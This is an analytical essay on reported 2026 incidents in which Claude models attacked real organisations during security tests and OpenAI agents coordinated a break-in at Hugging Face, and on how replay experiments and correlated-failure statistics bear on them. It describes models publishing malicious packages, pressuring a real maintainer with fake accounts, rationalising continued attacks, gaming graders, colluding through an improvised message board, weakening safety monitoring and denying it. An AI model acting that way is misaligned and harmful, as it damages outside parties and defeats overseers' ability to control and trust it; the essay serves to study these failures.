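In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the computers of three real organisations during security tests. It knew of only six such runs, too few for a reliable average. But each run had a transcript, so investigators could restart a model partway through the transcript and count how often it did the same thing.

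In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed.

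| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one of nearly the same name, and copied its users' data |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down, then stopped |
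| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outsider's machine after failing to abort a broken task |

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic judged the Claude incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and thought they had therefore concluded, "arguably reasonably", that everything they reached was part of the exercise. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target would not prove that a model had left the simulation. The models had also kept to the task they were given, and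 the most recent of the three had stopped once it identified its target as real.

That last observation came from a single run. Suppose a reliable model would stop at that point 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 5.5% of the time, the rate Anthropic later measured. A reliable model would then be about 16 times as likely to stop, so the single stop was fair evidence of reliability. But Anthropic noticed only after seeing all three incidents that the newest model had behaved best, and it warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

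Outside readers had doubts too. Willison (2026) wrote on the same day that such incidents were turning into "something of a pattern", and Forkast objected that the infrastructure failure was real but the behavioural data made the explanation more complicated. A stronger objection came on August 4, when UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in its tests as well. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person into accepting it. UK AISI had switched internet access on deliberately, so an accidental connection could not explain this incident.

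On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now named two faults in the models. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Much of the evidence for both came from replaying the incidents.

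### How replay works

A replay experiment has five steps.

1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before an important decision.
2. Restore the context, meaning everything the model had in front of it at that moment, including its own earlier reasoning and the results of its actions.
3. Let the model continue from there many times. Some replays last a single turn, while in longer ones another AI system makes up the replies from the outside world.
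4. Classify each continuation by whether the model took the action in question. The share that did is the replay rate.
5. Edit one piece of evidence in the restored context, rerun the model as many times again, and compare the two rates.

The replay rate estimates how likely the model was to take the action once it had reached that point, but not how likely it was to reach that point. If one run in 10,000 reaches the point, and the model attacks in 80% of replays from there, a new run has only a one in 12,500 chance of leading to an attack. Investigators who replay only the last moments before a disaster will therefore nearly always find that it was likely.

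In the fifth step, investigators edit the replay as an experiment. Two real runs differ in many ways, but an edited replay differs from an unedited one only in the edit, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the edit. It may still come from a side effect of the edit rather than the intended change to the evidence.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model spent hundreds of actions attacking systems that it thought were other contestants' targets. At action 1,238 it recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. This restraint reassured Anthropic in July, but it was probably good luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from action 1,238, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

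| Change to the restored context | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral text inserted into the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Text inserted asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Text inserted asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral text is a control. The model stopped in 14% of replays with it and 5.5% with no insertion, so the effect of asserting that the situation is real is better measured from 14%, though it is very large from either baseline. The fall from 5.5% to zero is less convincing unless there were many replays. A model that stops 5.5% of the time has about a 6% chance of never stopping in 50 replays, and about a 0.3% chance in 100.

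Ten actions is a short window, and a model that carries on through one window may stop in a later one. If each window brings a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping at some point in 12 windows is

1 − (1 − 0.055)^12 = 49%

If the decisions are fully correlated, a model that does not stop in the first window never will, and the probability after 12 windows is still 5.5%. Many cases fall in between. For example, if half of all continuations have an 11% chance of stopping in each window and the other half have none, the probability after 12 windows is 38%. Anthropic does not know which case is closest to the truth. Replays of 120 actions would show this directly, but they would depend more on invented replies. Even 49% may be too high, because the 5.5% applies to a moment when the model had just read a real company's name.

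Other edited replays supported part of the July explanation. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model then gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target had shut down, and within ten turns in 40% of replays that started from the point where it had been debating whether the internet was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but a misconfiguration stopped the command from working. A usable exit might have prevented both incidents despite the flaws in the models' reasoning.

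### Mythos 5 and the signs that its target was real

In July, Anthropic had attributed Mythos 5's attack to the model's belief that the internet was simulated. If that belief caused the attack, weakening it should make the attack rarer. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcript from two points, one where the model was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. Anthropic followed each replay for five turns.

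At the second point, Mythos 5 wrote in about 11% of replays that its target might be real. With added signs of a real system, it wrote this in about 88%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. In one replay, it wrote that it was facing either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

When Anthropic added a line saying that the server was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the July explanation was right that the model would hold back from a target it knew to be real. But Mythos 5 usually needed proof before it would stop, whereas a person who thought there was a fair chance of attacking a stranger's computer would stop without it.

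Anthropic also tested whether the model had judged the evidence fairly. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% of the results as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

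Not all of that gap is bias, because the model in the incident had read a prompt telling it that it had no internet access, and the copies had not. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Ten independent details, each three times as probable on the real internet, would still have shifted the odds to about 59 to 1 in favour of the real internet. But if a thorough simulation would have reproduced the same ten details, they should not have changed the odds at all. A model that trusted its instructions therefore had some reason to discount individual signs that the copies took at face value.

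Other findings are harder to excuse. Mythos 5 took the date 2026 on the systems it reached as proof that they were staged, although the year really was 2026. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked about real-world harm, the model admitted that harm was possible in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, it then claimed to be certain that the environment was simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

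The answers also changed during the run. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, about 1,300 actions later, that share was close to zero, although it had seen no good evidence of a simulation in between. As the attack progressed, the model apparently became more confident in its excuse that none of it was real.

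### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, because the names nearly matched and the site was reachable. When asked at various points whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

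In edited replays, Anthropic therefore varied the signs of permission as well as the signs of reality.

| Change to the restored context | Only read from the real site | Went further, for example by changing data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
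| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 69% to 23%. The small difference made by the business record is much less certain, because its 95% interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 17. The replays could have missed a moderate effect, although there was little reason to expect one from a model that already accepted that the company was real.

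The two incidents therefore call for different remedies. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, but Anthropic had not included one in any of the prompts. Mythos 5 would have needed a reminder at the right moment. Anthropic tested this by inserting a message that restricted the model to the hosts named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the message, and in 40% when three turns did. Without the message, it never stopped.

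### A rare trigger and a common failure

In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The behaviour was less of a freak event than that rate makes it look. For its September report, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran each of eight models through it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

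Both figures can be right, because the first is an overall rate and the second is a conditional failure rate. In these incidents the trigger condition was roughly a model that could not solve its exercise by permitted means and had a way onto the real internet. We can work backwards from the two rates:

share of runs that met the trigger = (6 / 141,006) / 0.82 = about 1 in 19,300

That amounts to about seven runs out of 141,006. Mythos 5 accounted for only one of the six harmful runs, so 82% is probably too high for the group. At 31%, about 19 runs would have met the trigger. Either way, very few runs met the trigger, and the behaviour was common in those that did. If all 141,006 runs had met it with a model like Mythos 5, more than 115,000 would have ended in serious harm. If one run in a hundred had met it, the overall rate would have been about 190 times the rate Anthropic observed.

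So the figure of one in 23,500 measures how rarely Anthropic's test environments went wrong in a particular way, and is almost no guide to how Claude behaves when they do. It is a rough measure even of the environments. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model was attempting the same exercise and mistook the same company for the target, so they count as little more than one event. The rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million, many of them unrelated to security, and found no further cases as severe. Seven harmful runs would be one in 69 million of those transcripts, or one in 1.3 million of the 9.2 million that the first stage of the search picked out for signs of internet access. None of these totals is limited to runs in which a model was stuck and could get out.

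The UK tests come closer to a conditional rate from real events, because UK AISI had given every run internet access.

| Mythos 5 runs | Conditions | Share with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Real UK tests with internet access | 21% took unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders |
| 500 | Simulated UK scenarios | 60% tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
| 150 | Simulated Anthropic exercise | 82% took a severely harmful action |

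With only 43 runs, the 95% interval for the first figure is about 11% to 35%, well below the simulated rates. Mythos 5 may have solved some of those exercises by permitted means, in which case it met only half of the trigger. A second model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across both models, but cautioned that they clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them from a single sustained effort by one agent. The number of runs with unsanctioned actions is therefore a better guide to the rate than the number of actions.

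### Why 82% may be too high

With 150 runs, the 82% has a sampling error of only about six points either way, and its other problems are larger. Anthropic ran the exercise with an AI auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour, which a fixed environment would not do. "Severely harmful" covered actions ranging from faking an identity to breaking into an outsider's system. And nobody knows how often a real task is both impossible and unclear about what the model may do.

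The results are also harder to interpret because the environment really was simulated. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it dealt with for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. If it would have stopped when dealing with real people, these runs overstate the danger.

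But Mythos 5 had also claimed to be in a simulation during the real incident, when it wasn't. A model that would attack real people is therefore about as likely to produce a harmful run with this claim as a model that would attack only simulated ones, so the claim barely helps to tell them apart. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating harmful runs as important evidence of a fault even when the model says it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

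### UK AISI's own replays

Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI investigated the UK incident separately from Anthropic, but the two groups shared their findings. They restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted its malicious code. Long runs overflow a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, which the researchers edited. They first replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns, and a simulator supplied the replies.

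With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, which by the rule of three puts the true rate above roughly 88%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

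This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line reduced the rate of the original attack to zero. The results may differ because Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had read and observed the model for five turns, while UK AISI put its clarifications in a summary and gave the model ten times as long to drift back to its plan. This explanation fits Anthropic's experiment with reminders, which lost much of their effect within three turns. UK AISI also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

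Järviniemi and colleagues found better evidence of bias than Anthropic's test with isolated results did. They listed 15 kinds of argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and judged them all invalid. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides, yet the researchers saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. However, the researchers did the judging themselves, already knowing that the maintainer was real.

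They then built 100 new scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Their results match Anthropic's for Mythos 5 but not for its successors.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's exercise | Tried to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

UK AISI counted a narrower class of action, which explains part of the difference. The scenarios and simulated worlds also differed. A conditional failure rate therefore has to come with a description of the condition and of what counts as a failure, because these can change the rate a hundredfold. Mythos 5 still did much worse than the other three models in both tests.

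The low figures for the newer Claude models may be less reassuring than they look, because Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models have improved or have become better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer models suspected this much more often. Models from OpenAI behaved similarly, with GPT-6 Astra trying to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. But in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes the 32% figure hard to interpret.

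### What a replay inherits

A replay starts from a transcript in which the model has usually already done something wrong. Models tend to continue what they have been doing, so the earlier misbehaviour may partly explain a high replay rate. Anthropic's full simulations avoid this problem by starting from the beginning, but the simulated world is more artificial. UK AISI's scenarios began partway through, with a summary of failed attempts at the task.

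The problem gets worse when investigators replay a transcript with a different model. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay that started where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but it almost always proceeded when the replay started where the internal research model began attacking its neighbours. A reviewer who had tried only one of these transcripts would have judged Opus 5 either completely safe or completely unsafe. In both cases, Opus 5 was continuing another model's reasoning, which it might never have produced itself.

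Another weakness is that the simulator invents the replies a model receives. It may get details of a real attack wrong, such as when a password fails or how long a website takes to respond, and the model may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often.

AI systems also classified most of the results, and there were too many for Anthropic's researchers to check all of them by hand. Grading errors tend to affect comparisons less than absolute rates. If the grader missed one attack in ten in every version, the Opus 4.7 rates of 69% and 23% would become 62% and 21%, and the conclusion would be the same. Absolute rates also depend on what the grader looks for. From the same point in its transcript, Mythos 5 proceeded in about 77% of single-turn replays in one experiment, but acted outside the exercise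 in about 45% of five-turn replays in another. The longer replays gave the lower figure, presumably because the two graders counted different things.

Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than it trusts replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. This is surprising, given that its first account was wrong because it took the written reasoning at face value. Replays depend on details of the set-up, but they do not require a model to report its own motives correctly.

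METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts of the British incident. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document and relies on that document alone.

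### The search for a cause in training

Rerunning an incident can show which evidence a model responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in about 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training did not seem to be rewarding them. Most did not involve simulations. In the most common kind, the model justified breaking a rule by reasoning that the tests would not check it.

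Anthropic found one decision that it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included early versions of tasks that the model could not complete legitimately, and rewarded it only for accepting failure on them. The second version's training left these tasks out and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

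Anthropic later ran a cleaner experiment, taking a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continuing its training with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 across 12 test scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the partly trained model that both started from. This is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning. It is weaker evidence that leaving out the original tasks caused the break-in, because the copy trained on a wider set of tasks than the one Anthropic had removed.

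Anthropic now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behaviour. The small drop in test scores had looked like ordinary variation. Before the incidents, Anthropic had not run a test that combined a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the target was real, so the scores could not have shown how much worse the second version would behave in that situation.

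## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: many agents failing together

Each of Claude's break-ins involved one agent working alone, but hundreds of agents acted together in OpenAI's incident the same month. The number of agents that misbehaved is therefore a poor guide to how likely such an attack was.

From July 7, 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that by July 13 about 1,200 of them had joined a message board that agents had improvised on a shared server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took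 part in an attack on Hugging Face that gave them access to its production systems and private code. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI didn't find evidence linking the break-in to its agents until July 20.

The attack gained the agents nothing. They had worked out how to produce their flags by a forbidden shortcut, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they got the flags. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company largely to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

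### Two investigations of the same events

OpenAI and the outside team both published their reports on August 26. OpenAI could use its own servers, staff and training records. It reconstructed events from April to July, searched millions of training and test runs for similar behaviour, and had the security company CrowdStrike help validate its key findings. The main weakness of its report is that OpenAI was investigating itself.

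Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the research firm Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

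For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nearly every agent in such a sample will look like an attacker. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected because they mentioned the message board. The team traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But the great majority of agents never found the board, and the transcripts left them out, so the team could not compare them with the agents that did find it.

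The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case they found was a small test.

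### Causes the investigators found

Both investigations found that agents that could not solve their tasks kept looking for another way to pass. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each of the 198 was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as each of the other 700.

More than 198 of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into using the specified weakness. If that also holds for OpenAI's 898 tasks, at least 269 were impossible, and OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to at least 71 of them. They could have done so by cheating, since the grader did not check their method.

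OpenAI also looked for causes in training and found that some agents had been rewarded for cheating, which makes a model more likely to cheat again. Cheating, probing the surrounding computer systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. This fits OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it, because many other things change during training and OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without those rewards.

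OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as another key driver. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Anthropic's replays support this remedy, since Claude often gave up on a broken task once it could do so without penalty. OpenAI also names gaps in its safeguards. The tests ran without the protections it applies to its products, and without the monitors it used elsewhere to read models' reasoning.

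The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about the grader. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, GPT-5.6 Sol classified about 60 as mainly wanting such clues and about 30 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, keeping solutions off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

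### Whether the combination was rare

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to saying it was bad luck. The events were impossible tasks, agents persisting over long runs, and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

OpenAI may not have expected this combination of conditions, but it was not rare. If three conditions are independent and each holds in one run out of 100, all three will hold in one run out of a million. The conditions in this incident were more common than that. At least a fifth of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved. OpenAI had deliberately given some agents very large budgets for reasoning, and it found that they rarely gave up. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. The conditions were also linked, because an agent with an impossible task worked for longer, which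 made it more likely to find the board. With tens of thousands of agents running, some were almost certain to meet all three conditions.

The claim is more defensible if it is about OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in a product. However, the chance of an incident can fall by much less than the rate for each agent. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of breaking out, about 100 will. If each agent's chance falls to 0.01%, the expected number is one, and there is still a 63% chance of at least one breakout. One breakout may be enough to cause an incident if that agent can tell the others how it got out.

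### Why 700 agents are not 700 independent events

Seven hundred independent failures would be enough to estimate a failure rate precisely. These 700 agents were far from independent. Let *r* be the correlation between the behaviour of any two agents. It is 0 if knowing what one agent did is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if they always do the same thing. When every pair of *n* agents has the same correlation, the variance of their average behaviour is

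σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

where σ² is the variance for a single agent. For independent agents, it would be σ²/*n*. The correlated agents therefore provide only as much evidence about the average as a smaller number of independent ones. This smaller number is the effective sample size:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between agents | Effective sample size of 700 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 700 |
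| 0.01 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

The same formula reduced 400 correlated house sales to about 10 in the Zillow example. Strictly, the calculation should include every agent that could have attacked, not just the 700 that did. This hardly changes the answer, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 agents count as about 10.

Nobody can measure *r* from a single week, because it depends on how much agents' behaviour varies between occasions. But Wijk and colleagues found several reasons to think *r* was high. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and all or nearly all had tasks from the same test. The agents shared a mistaken belief about the grader and recruited one another. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent found a way in. In a random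 sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

We can estimate *r* if we assume how often such weeks occur. Suppose that one week in 100 produces a message board with an attack under way, that 90% of agents then join in, and that none attack in other weeks. An agent's overall chance of attacking in a given week is then *p* = 0.9%. For behaviour that either happens or doesn't, *r* is the variance of the weekly chance divided by *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.00802 / 0.00892, or about 0.9, so the 700 agents count as little more than one observation. The true correlation was lower than 1, because some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join.

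Correlation makes the incident weaker evidence about the failure rate, but it makes the risk worse. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of attacking in any week. If they are independent, about 100 will attack every week, and hardly ever more than 140. If they all act alike, none will attack in 99 weeks out of 100, and all 10,000 will attack in the other week. The average is the same, but a company that watched the identical agents for 20 weeks would have an 82% chance of seeing no attacks. A risk model that treats agents as independent is therefore wrong even if its rate for a single agent is right.

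Blocking communication would stop agents from recruiting one another, but copies of one model might still respond to an impossible task in the same way. Investigators could restart the agents with and without the messages they had read to show how much the messages and the shared model each contributed. But OpenAI had deactivated and locked away the main model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not run it either.

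### What OpenAI had seen since May

An attack in July could still have been bad luck if nothing like it had happened before. OpenAI's records show several precursors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents first leave a file of their own on the shared server |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note there asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents gain forbidden internet access, and an OpenAI team sees this and activity on a message board |
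| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |

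The events of May and June should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had been 99% confident in a risk model that put the chance of agents breaking out in any month at one in 1,000, and gave the other 1% to a rival model that put it at one in four. The overall chance of a breakout in the next month was then about 0.35%. A breakout in May would have been 250 times as probable under the rival model, so it raises that model's probability from 1% to 72%. The chance of another breakout in June becomes 18%, about 50 times the earlier figure. After a second breakout in June, the rival model is almost certainly right, and the chance for July is 25%. It would therefore be wrong to call July's breakout a one-in-1,000 event, because OpenAI should have dropped that estimate after the breakout in May.

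This reasoning applies only if the earlier events had the same cause. The May events closely resembled those in July. In both, agents that could not complete a task as intended looked for a way round the restrictions and left messages for others on the shared server. The July repair came close to testing whether the cause was the same, because OpenAI blocked the known weakness and erased the messages but did not change the models or the impossible tasks. Agents were back on the internet about three hours after the earliest runs in the outside team's transcripts began. Some of them came from a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, so the earlier events may have contributed to the July attack as well as giving warning of it.

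Staff who saw an ambiguous signal have a reasonable defence, because warnings look clearer in hindsight and a security team may receive hundreds of alerts that come to nothing. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The defence is weaker for the sightings in late May, which were less ambiguous. If a risk model assumes that agents cannot reach the internet, a single agent that does so disproves that assumption, however many other alerts are false.

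Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, but other staff had identified it when responding to the June 27 alert. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a team saw the board on several occasions, including in late May, and decided not to interfere or tell senior staff. OpenAI's report confirms a decision not to stop the run in June, but for May it records only that a team observed the activity.

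OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI studied the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident again is a fairly easy test. An alert also would not have helped if staff had let the run continue, as they did in June. A change to the rules may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The team running the agents therefore has to show that nothing is wrong, as a bank in the yellow zone does.

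### Objections to OpenAI's account

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that OpenAI thinks the problem is "mostly prosaic". In an earlier post, Mowshowitz had welcomed OpenAI's costly new safeguards but doubted that the company could solve future problems while it saw this one as "a practical engineering problem". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers share part of this worry and say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

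OpenAI's position has moved towards its critics'. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It too calls the incident a "warning shot", and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. Mowshowitz also objects, correctly, that the technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, but OpenAI quoted many examples in the blog post it published the same day.

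The help that agents gave one another fits an ordinary explanation least well. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks in experiments meant to benefit the group. An agent that had only learned to seek a high score on its own task should seldom do this. Some of these agents reasoned that their own chances of success were already close to zero, which makes the risk less puzzling, but others still had large budgets left. OpenAI suggests that the cooperation spread from training in which it had allowed agents to work in teams. This is plausible, but neither investigation tested it.

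The critics and OpenAI disagree about how hard the problem will be to fix, but their disagreement does not support the view that the incident was bad luck. In its technical report, OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training, and another incident is more likely when the cause is common.

### When the cause is unknown

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. They happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's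 coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also says the reason is still unknown.

Admitting that the cause is unknown is better than presenting a guess as a finding. But if a company says only that, readers may assume that the failure was a fluke. An honest statement should therefore include the exposure (here, the number of runs in which an agent could have weakened the monitoring), any precursors, the explanations still under consideration, and how well each fits the evidence. For example, if the cause were excessive persistence, agents would weaken monitoring mainly when it got in the way of their task. Evidence that they also weakened it at other times would make that explanation less likely.

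Persistence does not explain the false denial very well either. The agent may no longer have had a record of its action, or it may have had the record and misreported it. Investigators could restart the agent 100 times with the record and 100 times without it, asking each time what it had done. A missing record would be the likely cause if the agent denied the action twice with the record and 60 times without it, but not if it denied the action about 60 times either way. The statement should describe any such tests, including inconclusive ones, and list those still planned.

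The company should also leave some probability for a cause that nobody has thought of. It might give 60% to excessive persistence, 20% to a misunderstanding about permission and 20% to something not on its list. As in Ord and colleagues' formula, the 20% for an unlisted cause limits how low any estimate of the risk can go. Until investigators know more, the company can plan for the highest rate that its record does not rule out. If there were two independent cases in 10,000 comparable runs, the upper end of the 95% Poisson interval would be about seven in 10,000.

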